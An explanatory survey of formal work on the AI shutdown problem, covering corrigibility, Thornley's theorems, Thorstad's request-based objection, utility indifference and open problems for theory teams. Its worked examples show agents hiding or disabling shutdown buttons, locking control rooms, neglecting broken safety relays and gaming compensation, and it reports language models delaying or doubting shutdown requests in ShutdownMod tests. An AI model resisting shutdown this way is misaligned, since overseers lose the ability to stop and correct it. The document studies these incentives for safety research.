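# Open Formal Problems in the AI Shutdown Problem for Small Theory Teams

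## The shutdown problem and what proof can settle

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when its operators tell it to, does not interfere with the instruction, and otherwise does its job well. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a program that browses the web and writes code. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) framed the problem and gave it a small formal model. Soares and colleagues used a shutdown button because they wanted a case simple enough to write down in full that would still show the difficulties of correcting a capable machine. They did not expect anyone to put a literal button on an advanced AI.

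Most software does not raise the shutdown problem. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero has no information about its off switch and no way to stop people from using it, so whether it keeps running depends only on what people want. The problem can arise with an agent that has this information and can prevent shutdown, for example by disabling the switch or copying itself to another server.

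### Why a goal gives a reason to stay on

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2016) uses a chess robot to explain why an agent might resist being shut down. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it cannot play while it is off, then it has a reason to keep itself on. The argument does not depend on a fear of death or a survival instinct, and it applies to other goals too, such as fetching coffee or making money. Omohundro says it does not apply to a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.

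Arguments that appeal to "almost any goal" support less than their proponents sometimes claim. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from the space of all possible desires. He finds a bias towards keeping those desires intact and towards keeping later choices open, but no bias towards survival as such.

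These are good objections to a forecast that advanced AI will resist shutdown by default, but they matter much less for the design problem. Developers don't choose an agent's desires at random. They train agents for tasks, and an agent does most tasks better when it is running than when it is not. The objections don't refute the conditional claim that an agent has a reason to prevent shutdown if continued operation serves its goals better than shutdown does. Something else about the agent then has to outweigh or remove that reason.

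Soares and colleagues argue against using a penalty for tampering to outweigh an agent's incentive to interfere with shutdown. An agent that still gains by influencing its programmers will search for a way to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues don't want to run a machine that conducts that search, even if they expect the search to fail. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Theorists therefore look for agents that have no incentive to interfere.

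### Three requirements, and a longer list

Thornley asks for an agent that does the following:

1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues goals competently.

A machine that sits idle until someone presses the button meets the first two requirements, so the third is needed to rule it out. The third also matters in practice, because if nobody can build agents that are both useful and safe to switch off, developers may well build useful ones that aren't safe to switch off.

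The words "or cause" in the second requirement rule out an agent that tries to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent, if it could not reach its own button, might do deliberate harm to get its programmers to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, on the grounds that people may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise end in catastrophe. It also limits the remaining requirements to stated circumstances, in particular those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. These requirements are weaker than Thornley's, so a proof that no agent of some kind can meet Thornley's leaves open whether an agent of that kind could meet Thorstad's.

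The 2015 paper asks for more than either. Its authors call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, and they list at least four things that this involves:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
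- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or rewrites itself.

Only the first item overlaps much with Thornley's requirements, and it is broader because the word "alter" means a corrigible agent has to let people change its goals as well as stop it. The other three require the agent to be honest in general, maintain the safety equipment, and pass corrigibility on to systems it creates. Thornley rules out manipulation only where the button is at stake.

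Soares and colleagues include inheritance again when they narrow their focus from corrigibility in general to the shutdown button. Four of their five conditions there amount to Thornley's three requirements, with "prevent" and "cause" listed separately. The fifth says that the agent should build successor agents, meaning agents that it creates or turns itself into, only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. Thornley's version has no such clause, so an agent could satisfy it by obeying its own button and never interfering with it, yet still create a helper that has no button.

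### Trajectories, lotteries and expected utility

In proofs about such agents, time moves in discrete steps. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, defined as a sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. Its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. A trajectory can often be written as just the amount the agent achieves at each step. For a chess robot that plays three good games an hour, ⟨3, shutdown⟩ is a trajectory of length 1, and ⟨3, 3, 3, shutdown⟩ is a trajectory of length 3 with nine games in it.

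An agent seldom knows which trajectory it will get. What it chooses between are lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, and the probabilities in them are Thornley's way of representing the agent's own beliefs rather than any objective chances. Expected utility theory then assigns each trajectory *t* a number *u*(*t*), its utility, and values a lottery by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

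EU = *p*₁*u*(*t*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*t*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*t*ₙ)

Let the robot's utility be the number of good games it plays, and suppose it thinks there is a 0.5 chance that its owner will switch it off after the first hour. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6 games over the two trajectories above. Now suppose it could hide the switch. Doing so would take up enough of the first hour that it would play one fewer good game, but would cut the chance of an early shutdown to 0.1. The robot would then expect 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4 games, so it hides the switch if it maximises expected utility. It would still do so if hiding the switch meant losing any number of games below 2.4, but would leave the switch alone if the loss were greater.

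This arithmetic also applies outside the shutdown problem. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online walk-through of the 2015 paper, shows the same pattern in casino bets, where a gambler accepts a smaller consolation prize in exchange for better odds of winning the main prize.

### Preference, completeness and gaps

What does it mean to say that a robot prefers one lottery to another? Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses a behavioural definition. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X when offered the two. If it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y, it lacks a preference between them. The definition makes no claim about what the agent feels or judges, which is convenient for machines whose inner workings nobody understands very well. (Thornley's 2024 paper starts elsewhere. It takes "weakly prefers", roughly "finds at least as good",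 as a basic notion and defines the rest from that. Anyone carrying a proof from one paper to the other should check which definition it relies on.)

There are two ways to lack a preference, and much of the later theory depends on the difference between them. Suppose an ice cream customer sometimes picks pistachio over mint and sometimes mint over pistachio, but always picks mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Which would the customer pick between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips?

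If the customer was indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, adding chocolate chips they like to the mint will make them reliably choose it. But many people would still choose pistachio on some days and mint with chocolate chips on others. Such a customer has a preferential gap between pistachio and mint, which is a lack of preference that persists when one of the options gets slightly better or slightly worse. *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, an earlier essay by Thornley, compares two identical envelopes that hold three dollar bills each. An extra dollar in either envelope would decide the choice, so this is indifference. The choice between a career as an accountant and one as a clown is usually different, because a small raise for the clown would not decide it.

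An agent's preferences are complete if every lack of preference is indifference, and incomplete if at least one is a preferential gap. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including completeness, chooses between lotteries as if it were maximising expected utility. An agent with gaps cannot be described this way, because no single utility function can assign pistachio the same utility as plain mint and also the same utility as something better than plain mint.

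The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers do not consider completeness a requirement of rationality, but that most decision theorists require an agent to be able to fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other rules, especially transitivity. The ice cream customer easily meets this requirement, since they can rank pistachio above both kinds of mint, below both, or between them, and each ranking is consistent.

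This matters for shutdown because a robot that is merely indifferent between a short life and a long one will prefer whichever includes an extra game of chess, while a robot with a wide enough preferential gap between them still prefers neither.

### Three tests for a pen-and-paper question

A small team without a laboratory can answer only some of the questions that shutdown research raises. Three tests help identify the ones it can answer.

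A formal problem should be one that a proof or a counterexample can settle. "Does every agent that satisfies these conditions leave the button alone?" qualifies, because someone could either derive the result or describe an agent that satisfies the conditions and still interferes. "What counts as shutting down?" does not, because someone has to decide what to require of the agent before there is anything to prove. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that receives the shutdown signal halfway through putting up a building. They are unsure whether it should stop its heavy machinery at once, perhaps endangering people nearby, or spend days dismantling what it has built. They are also unsure how much effort an agent should put into keeping its successors obedient. An agent required to do whatever it takes might pour its resources into repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

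There should also be a partial result to build on. A question with no earlier results may still have a proof, but a team of two or three people cannot tell whether finding it would take a month or a career. Thornley's theorems on why agents interfere with the button are a good starting point. Each rests on an explicit list of conditions, and an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of them, so a team can study what happens when each condition is dropped. By contrast, the 2015 paper closes by suggesting that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether. That may be right, but the paper offers no replacement, so it gives a team no theorem to attempt.

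Finally, the answer must not depend on how trained models behave. Thornley expects a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that those conditions lead to the right behaviour, and a method of training agents to satisfy them. Theorists can work on the conditions and the proof, but it takes experiments to find out whether the training succeeds. It also takes experiments to find out whether today's language models stop when told to, which *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests by inserting shutdown requests into recorded agent runs. A theorem that doesn't depend on such experiments describes what an agent would do if it had certain preferences, whether or not anyone knows how to make one.

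Theorists have proposed several solutions to the shutdown problem. One compensates the agent so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Another leaves the agent unsure what its human wants, which gives it a reason to defer. Others give the agent no preference about when shutdown comes, or rank shutdown above the task. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, instead makes shutdown itself the agent's goal.

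## Theorems on why ordinary agents interfere with shutdown

Each of these proposals changes what an ordinary agent believes or how it chooses. Three theorems that Thornley published in 2024 help identify what could be changed. Soares and colleagues had already shown that expected utility maximisers often have an incentive to interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley doesn't assume that agents maximise expected utility, so his results cover more agents, and he derives what the agent does as well as what it has an incentive to do.

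### A choice about the button and nothing else

The First Theorem concerns a moment when the agent can affect the chance of a press and nothing else. Thornley calls this a shutdown-influencing state. The agent has three actions:

- *Prevent*: it tries to stop the press, and then expects one with probability *f*.
- *Leave*: it doesn't touch the button, and expects a press with probability *g*.
- *Cause*: it tries to bring the press about, and expects one with probability *h*.

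These probabilities satisfy 0 ≤ *f* < *g* < *h* ≤ 1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately and gets a lottery *P*. Otherwise it continues and gets a lottery *U*. Because trajectories include the agent's own actions, each lottery strictly speaking has three versions: *P*₁ and *U*₁ follow Prevent, *P*₂ and *U*₂ follow Leave, and *P*₃ and *U*₃ follow Cause. The three versions differ only in which of these actions they record.

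A commenter on Thornley's online post of the theorems pointed out that a competent agent always makes a press of the shutdown button less likely, ideally because its work leaves people with no wish to shut it down. Thornley replied that in a shutdown-influencing state, the agent can influence only the probability of shutdown. Doing better work changes more than that probability, so it falls outside the theorem.

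Suppose a robot assigns utility 10 to continuing to operate and 2 to shutting down. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, it expects a press with probability 0.5. It could cut that probability to 0.1 by locking the door to the control room.

Leave: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

Prevent: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2

Suppose a robot assigns utility 10 to carrying on and 2 to shutting down, and locking the door would lower the chance that its shutdown button is pressed by *g* − *f* = 0.4. Locking the door would raise its expected utility by (*g* − *f*) × (10 − 2) = 3.2, so a robot that maximises expected utility locks it. The gain is positive whenever carrying on is worth more to the robot than shutting down, however small the reduction in probability. If the robot instead raised the chance of a press to 0.9, its expected utility would be only 2.8.

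### Six conditions and a proof

The First Theorem extends this to agents that may have no utility function. *X* ≿ *Y* means that the agent weakly prefers *X* to *Y*, *X* ≻ *Y* means that it strictly prefers *X* to *Y*, and *X* ~ *Y* means that it is indifferent between them. Thornley assumes the following.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer | If *X* ≿ *Y* given one option set, then *X* ≿ *Y* given every option set |
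| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and assesses its present actions accordingly | Prevent gives *fP*₁ + (1 − *f*)*U*₁, Leave gives *gP*₂ + (1 − *g*)*U*₂, Cause gives *hP*₃ + (1 − *h*)*U*₃ |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care in itself whether it tried to interfere | *t* ~ *t*′ if they differ only in actions taken in shutdown-influencing states |
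| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good parts of a lottery makes no difference | If *X* ~ *Y*, then *pX* + *qY* + *rZ* ~ *p*′*X* + *q*′*Y* + *rZ*, where *p* + *q* = *p*′ + *q*′ |
| Transitivity | Weak preferences chain together | If *X* ≿ *Y* and *Y* ≿ *Z*, then *X* ≿ *Z* |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers better odds of whatever it prefers | For *p* > *q*: *X* ≻ *Y* if and only if *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Y* ≻ *qX* + (1 − *q*)*Y* |

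An agent that satisfies all six, and prefers some *U* to the matching *P*, reliably chooses Prevent. If it prefers some *P* to the matching *U*, it reliably chooses Cause. (The framework also contains an assumption that links preference to behaviour: an agent reliably avoids an action if it prefers another one that is available.)

The proof of the first half, from Thornley's appendix, goes like this:

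1. *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ differ only in the recorded action. The agent doesn't care about that action, so it is indifferent between matching trajectories, and therefore between the three lotteries. The same goes for *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃.
2. Suppose *U*₁ ≻ *P*₁. Since *U*₂ ~ *U*₁ and *P*₁ ~ *P*₂, Transitivity gives *U*₂ ≻ *P*₂.
3. Because *f* < *g*, Better Chances gives *fP*₂ + (1 − *f*)*U*₂ ≻ *gP*₂ + (1 − *g*)*U*₂.
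4. The left-hand lottery has the odds of Prevent but records the action Leave. The agent is indifferent between it and *fP*₁ + (1 − *f*)*U*₁, so by Transitivity *fP*₁ + (1 − *f*)*U*₁ ≻ *gP*₂ + (1 − *g*)*U*₂.
5. By Backward Induction, these are the lotteries that the agent takes Prevent and Leave to give. It therefore prefers Prevent to Leave, and the same steps with *h* in place of *g* show that it prefers Prevent to Cause.

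The argument uses Option Set Independence throughout. The agent cannot choose the hybrid lottery in step 3, so without this condition a preference involving that lottery would imply nothing about the agent's actual choice.

The indifference-shifting condition is stronger than it looks. If all the probability moves from *X* to *Y*, it reduces to the rule that if *X* ~ *Y*, then *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ~ *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z*. This is the independence axiom of expected utility theory, restricted to cases of indifference. Thornley chose the condition to be slightly weaker than independence, but has since accepted that the difference is not significant, because nearly every decision theory with defenders that violates one also violates the other.

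The First Theorem still holds under a much weaker condition than the original. Steps 1 and 4 of the proof swap each trajectory for an equally good one with the same probability, so it is enough to assume that such one-for-one swaps make no difference.

### Completeness makes a lack of preference rare

The First Theorem does not constrain an agent that lacks a preference between *U* and *P*. The Second Theorem concerns how easily an agent could lack such a preference. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity, and adds Completeness, which says that for all *X* and *Y*, either *X* ≿ *Y* or *Y* ≿ *X*. If an agent satisfying these conditions lacks a preference between *X* and *Y*, then it ranks everything better than *X* above *Y* and everything worse than *X* below *Y*. The same holds with *X* and *Y* swapped.

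In the proof, Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so a lack of preference between *X* and *Y* must be indifference, *X* ~ *Y*. If *X*⁺ ≻ *X*, Transitivity then gives *X*⁺ ≻ *Y*. The other cases work the same way.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It has six possible short trajectories, in which it discovers 0 to 5 facts, and six long ones with the same range. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. It can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one, because it ranks the long ones strictly against each other. So of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, it lacks a preference in at most 6 and has one in at least 30. In his later paper, Thornley calls the exact balance needed a "knife edge". The robot above would have that balance only if carrying on were worth exactly 2.

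The Second Theorem is well known and easy, as a commenter on the Thornley post complained, but Thornley replied that thinking along these lines first suggested to him that incomplete preferences might help. A more serious limitation is that the theorem counts pairs of trajectories, so 30 out of 36 is not a probability. Whether useful agents will *often* face a choice in which they prefer to interfere also depends on which choices they meet.

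### Patience puts a price on interference

In practice, interfering with shutdown takes time and energy that the agent could have used for its task. The discussion so far has ignored this. Thornley's Third Theorem is about how much an agent would give up to interfere.

It uses Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness again. It also assumes that a number represents how well the agent does at each step, and that the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same numbers and the same time of shutdown (Pareto Indifference). Lastly it needs some patience. Let **a**, **b** and **c** be stretches of a trajectory, possibly empty, and let *e* be a positive amount. The agent is patient in the relevant sense if

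⟨**a**, *i* − *e*, **b**, *j* + *ke*, **c**⟩ ≻ ⟨**a**, *i*, **b**, *j*, **c**⟩ ≻ ⟨**a**, *i* + *e*, **b**, *j* − *le*, **c**⟩

In words, it would give up *e* now to gain *ke* later, and would turn down an extra *e* now if that meant losing *le* later. It follows that at least one of these preferences holds:

- ⟨**a**, *i* − *e*, **b**, *j* + *ke*, **c**⟩ ≻ ⟨**a**, *i*, **b**, shutdown⟩, so the agent would give up *e* to avoid shutdown.
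- ⟨**a**, *i*, **b**, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨**a**, *i* + *e*, **b**, *j* − *le*, **c**⟩, so the agent would pass up *e* to get shutdown.

The proof compares the middle trajectory ⟨**a**, *i*, **b**, *j*, **c**⟩ with the shutdown trajectory ⟨**a**, *i*, **b**, shutdown⟩. By Completeness, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity then yields the first preference if the middle trajectory is at least as good, and the second if the shutdown trajectory is. A more patient agent accepts a smaller *k* and *l*, so it will give up more for a given later gain.

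Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down right after the first step or after a second step with no discoveries. Then ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ ~ ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so by Transitivity it would give up the 50 facts to delay shutdown by one step.

This theorem makes explicit that the conclusion depends on completeness, so the same commenter was a bit harsh in thinking that it added nothing to the informal argument that an agent willing to invest for later gains will also invest in staying on. But the theorem compares trajectories whose endings are certain, and it includes no action that uses resources and might fail. Thornley says only that the result "suggests" a willingness to spend resources on interference. That gap is easy to fill for an expected utility maximiser. The robot above,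 for example, would give up any amount up to 3.2 to lock the door.

### What an agent gives up by breaking each condition

Unless an agent can stay exactly indifferent about being shut down, it can avoid interfering only by violating one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley therefore asks of each condition whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help. On a first pass, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

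Backward Induction is a poor condition to give up, because an agent that doesn't think even one step ahead is unlikely to be much use. A more sensible alternative is resolute choice, in which the agent makes a plan and sticks to it. Thornley later relies on it to protect incomplete preferences. But resoluteness alone won't stop an agent from interfering with the button, because an agent that prefers to keep running can plan to prevent the press and stick to that plan.

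Better Chances looks like a minimum for sensible action under uncertainty, but an agent that ranks lotteries purely by their worst possible outcome violates it. If *f* is above zero, the robot's worst outcome is 2 whether it prevents the button press, causes it or does neither, so it has no preference among the three. Such a robot would be a very bad design, because it also has no preference between a tiny risk of disaster and a large one. Thorstad restates Better Chances using weak preferences instead of strict ones, and the worst-case agent satisfies that version along with the other five conditions, so the theorem fails without the strict version.

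Thornley finds it hard to see how violating Transitivity or the indifference-shifting condition could help, at least in the First Theorem. In the Second Theorem, violating Transitivity can have the same effect as violating Completeness. An agent could be indifferent between every short trajectory and every long one, yet prefer 5 facts to 4 when the length is the same. Its preferences would be complete but not transitive, and in choices between two options it would behave just like an agent with preferential gaps. Thornley went on to drop Completeness, which leads to agents with no preference about when they shut down.

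An agent with menu-dependent preferences violates Option Set Independence. It might prefer *X* to *Y* when those are the only options, but not when *Z* is also available. Thornley classes utility indifference, the proposal to compensate the agent when its shutdown button is pressed, as a violation of this kind. His example has three options: stay on and get 1, shut down now, or stay on and get 2. If only the first two are available, compensation makes the agent indifferent between them. If the third is available too, compensation makes the agent indifferent between shutting down and getting 2, so it now prefers shutting down to getting 1. A commenter objected that a compensated agent acts like an expected utility maximiser with the odd belief that the button won't be pressed, and that such an agent satisfies Option Set Independence. Whether utility indifference violates the condition seems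 to depend on whether the compensation varies with the available options, which the commenter conceded it might.

Developers could avoid the Third Theorem's conclusion by encouraging impatience, giving lower rewards for later results. But some impatience only reduces how much an agent will sacrifice to interfere with shutdown. Suppose the fact-finding agent counts facts at the second step at 0.4 of their value. It will no longer give up 50 facts now for 101 later, but it will still give up 40, because 10 + 0.4 × 101 is 50.4, which is more than the 50 it would get by giving up none. Thornley suggests that an agent with no patience at all would look to us as if it were flailing wildly.

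The remaining condition is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. An agent trained to dislike interfering for its own sake would violate it, and would also violate Pareto Indifference, since it cares about more than its results and its time of shutdown. With a penalty of 10 for locking the door, the robot in the example leaves the door alone, because locking it gains only 3.2. But the gain grows with the value of carrying on, and once that value exceeds 27, the robot locks the door. Ranking shutdown strictly above the task would remove the problem of the penalty being too small.

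Training an agent not to interfere with shutdown leaves the problem of generality. Developers might train an agent in situations where it can block someone's path to the button, and penalise it until it stops. Thornley points out that it could still build a decoy button, get another agent to do the blocking, or talk people out of pressing the button. Developers can train against each trick they think of, but they can't tell whether the agent has learned a general aversion to interfering or only aversions to specific tricks. There is also no simple rule for what counts as interference. Thornley observes that an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying its user.

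Other proposals keep all six conditions. An agent whose goal is shutdown falls under the second half of the First Theorem, and its designers accept that it will try to get the shutdown button pressed. An agent that learns what people want from their instructions can satisfy all six conditions and still shut down when told to, because the instruction changes which outcome it prefers.

### What a request changes

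Thorstad's objection of June 2026 starts from the fact that nobody asks the agent to do anything in Thornley's model. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, who has picked something up on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it, but when told to drop it, he prefers to drop it. The First Theorem describes what an agent does given the preferences it has before anyone makes a request, so Thorstad adds an earlier step to the model, at which a human may ask the agent to shut down.

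The request changes the agent's beliefs. It makes a press more likely, and more importantly it is evidence that something may go badly wrong if the agent carries on. Suppose that after the request the robot thinks carrying on has a 0.1 chance of an outcome worth −200, and is otherwise still worth 10. Carrying on is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11. Shutting down is still worth 2, so the robot prefers to shut down. With the same button probabilities as before, the sums come out as follows:

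| Action | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent (0.1) | 9.2 | −9.7 |
| Leave (0.5) | 6 | −4.5 |
| Cause (0.9) | 2.8 | 0.7 |

This is consistent with the First Theorem. The robot now prefers *P* to *U*, so it tries to cause the press, as the second half of the theorem predicts. But the lesson readers draw from the theorem, that agents usually prefer to carry on, may be true before a request and false afterwards.

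The request also changes the histories that the agent compares. Locking the door is an act of defiance only if someone has asked the agent to shut down. An agent that cares about respecting human preferences will mind locking the door after a request, though it might not mind otherwise, so Thorstad expects it to violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation once a request is part of the history.

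If the −200 stands for harm to people, a robot indifferent to human welfare doesn't count it. Carrying on is still worth 10, so the request gives the robot no reason to stop, and it locks the door. A robot that is only partly indifferent may do the same. Let *q* be the chance of disaster it infers from the request, and let *w* be the share of the 210-point loss that it counts. Carrying on is then worth 10 − 210*qw*, so the robot prefers shutdown only if *qw* is greater than 8/210, or about 0.038. With *q* at 0.1, a robot that counts a third of the harm still locks the door.

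Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives similar conditions in general terms. The incentive to weaken human control persists if the agent treats its goal as settled, the goal doesn't depend on the welfare of those in control, and the agent sees no corrective value in their intervention. The incentive reverses if the agent is unsure of its goal and trusts human judgement.

Thorstad anticipates this reply. He says that anyone who makes it has to defend the assumption that agents will care so little about people, which is a much stronger claim than that agents won't always do what we want. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but isn't going to eat him. The arithmetic supports his view when the stakes are very high. If the possible loss is a million points rather than 210, even a tiny concern for people is enough. An existential catastrophe would also set back many goals,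 so even a selfish agent might want to avoid one.

However, most shutdowns are nothing like this. Suppose the owner wants to replace the robot with a cheaper model. The robot learns of no disaster from the request, carrying on is still worth 10 to it, and it has a reason to stop only if it cares about the request as such. The two problems with trained aversions, strength and generality, therefore apply again. Thornley gives four reasons training might fail to produce the right attitude: developers may reward the wrong behaviour, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, nobody can check what it has learned, and it may start working against its developers during training. These reasons show why a designer would want a guarantee that holds even if some agents are indifferent to people, though they don't show that agents will be. So I think Thorstad's objection succeeds against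 arguments from the theorems to existential catastrophe, but the ordinary design problem remains.

An agent's beliefs, as well as its preferences, can lead it to resist shutdown. A request is evidence of danger only if the agent thinks it comes from someone with the authority and knowledge to make it. In the *ShutdownMod* tests, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, described the request as suspicious, the most common explanation. In another case, the model Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and still delayed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Doubt about the request corresponds to a low *q*, and attachment to the task corresponds to a low *w* or a high value for continuing.

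### Open questions

**Which conditions can a useful agent do without?**

- *Assumptions:* The agent is in a shutdown-influencing state and prefers *U* to *P*. Among lotteries with the same shutdown times, it prefers those that serve its task better. It satisfies all but one of the First Theorem's conditions, with one-for-one swaps in place of the indifference-shifting condition.
- *To prove or refute:* For each condition dropped, the agent still prefers to interfere for some values of *f*, *g* and *h*. An agent that never does would be a counterexample.
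- *Nearest known result:* The First Theorem, with all six conditions in place. A large enough penalty for interfering is a counterexample when the dropped condition is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The worst-case agent is not one for Better Chances, because it interferes when *f* is zero and fails the usefulness assumption.

**When does the result return after a request?**

- *Assumptions:* A human may ask the agent to shut down, as in Thorstad's model, but the agent also has an earlier chance to stop the request from arriving. (Thorstad's second requirement forbids this, yet his model has no such move.) The agent updates its beliefs on the request and need not maximise expected utility.
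- *To prove or refute:* There is an exact condition on the agent's beliefs about requests and its concern for people under which it prevents the press after a request. An agent that would comply with a request never prefers to block it beforehand.
- *Nearest known result:* For the expected utility maximiser above, the condition is *qw* < 8/210. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown instruction explicitly, in a game where the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. One of its requirements is that the robot never tries to block a shutdown that the human wants.

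## Utility indifference and its repairs

A request to shut down changes an agent's preferences only if the agent cares about people or learns something from the request. Utility indifference doesn't require the agent to do either. Designers leave the agent's task unchanged but add compensating utility when someone presses the shutdown button, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. Stuart Armstrong proposed the idea in a 2010 report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. According to *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, this was the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, then built a version of it into a model small enough to prove theorems about.

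### The compensating term

In the 2015 model, the agent takes a first action *a*, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a second action. Its designers supply a task utility *T* and a shutdown utility *S*, which is high if the agent shuts down properly. They combine the two like this:

*U* = *T* if nobody presses the button

*U* = *S* + *f*(*a*) if somebody does

The compensating term is

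*f*(*a*) = E[*T* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*]

Here E[*T* | no press; *a*] is the task utility the agent expects if it takes action *a* and nobody presses the button. Adding this term makes up for the work the agent loses by shutting down. Subtracting E[*S* | press; *a*] cancels the utility the agent expects from the shutdown itself, which might otherwise give it a reason to seek shutdown.

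*f* varies only with the first action, so by the time of a press it is a constant, and adding a constant to *S* doesn't change which second action is best. After a press, the agent therefore does whatever maximises *S*, which is to shut down. Since this choice doesn't depend on the value of *f*, the definition isn't circular, even though *f* depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on *U*, which contains *f*.

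Now let *p* be the chance of a press after action *a*. The agent's expected utility is

E[*U*; *a*] = *p*(E[*S* | press; *a*] + *f*(*a*)) + (1 − *p*)E[*T* | no press; *a*]

= *p*E[*T* | no press; *a*] + (1 − *p*)E[*T* | no press; *a*]

= E[*T* | no press; *a*]

The robot's expected utility no longer depends on the chance of a press. Take the robot that assigns 10 to carrying on and 2 to shutting down. Its compensation for shutting down is 8, so it expects 10 either way. If locking the control room door lowers its utility by 1, it expects 9 with the door locked, however much the lock reduces the chance of a press. It therefore doesn't lock the door. Until someone presses the button, it acts exactly like a robot that cares only about its task and is certain that nobody will press it.

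The size of the compensation matters. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder rule, which compensates the agent with the reward it expects once it has reached the point where shutdown can happen. Under this rule, the agent may still do better by avoiding that point or by turning itself into an agent without a shutdown button.

### What the compensated agent neglects

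Suppose the relay that cuts power to the robot's motors has worn out, so the motors would keep running after someone presses the shutdown button. Let *S* be −1,000 in that case. Replacing the relay takes a little time, which lowers the robot's task utility by 0.1.

| First action | *T* expected without a press | *S* expected after a press | Compensation | *U* expected after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
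| Replace the relay | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Leave it broken | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The robot leaves the relay broken. The damage to shutdown is enormous, but the compensation grows by the same amount, so the damage doesn't affect the robot's choice. Soares and colleagues prove this in general: of two first actions, the agent takes the one with the higher expected task utility, however small the difference and however badly that action does on *S*. Arbital credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with a similar objection to Armstrong's original version. Because the compensation subtracts the shutdown utility, an agent can expect more compensation if it removes its own shutdown function.

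The same theorem covers successor agents. Suppose the robot is writing software to run the cranes on a building site, and could include a routine that safely halts them when someone presses the button. If that takes any extra effort, the robot leaves the routine out, because cranes that keep moving are just another way to get a low *S*. If both versions take the same effort, the robot has no preference, and whether the cranes obey depends on chance.

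Soares and colleagues think this will be hard to fix, because their condition on successors conflicts with their condition that the agent maximise *T* until someone presses the button. A pure task maximiser that expects no press would never sacrifice any task performance for obedience, so an agent that does has to depart slightly from maximising *T*.

The agent's third failure comes from the condition "no press" in its expected utility. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the task yields 20 or 0, and people occasionally press the button for reasons unrelated to the coin. If the robot simply watches the coin, it expects

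0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10

The robot could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin comes up bad. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin comes up good, so the expected task utility given no press is 20. The robot would build the arm even if doing so lowered task utility by 9, because 11 is still more than 10. The coin is still fair, so the robot's owners get a finished task half the time and a robot that has switched itself off the other half.

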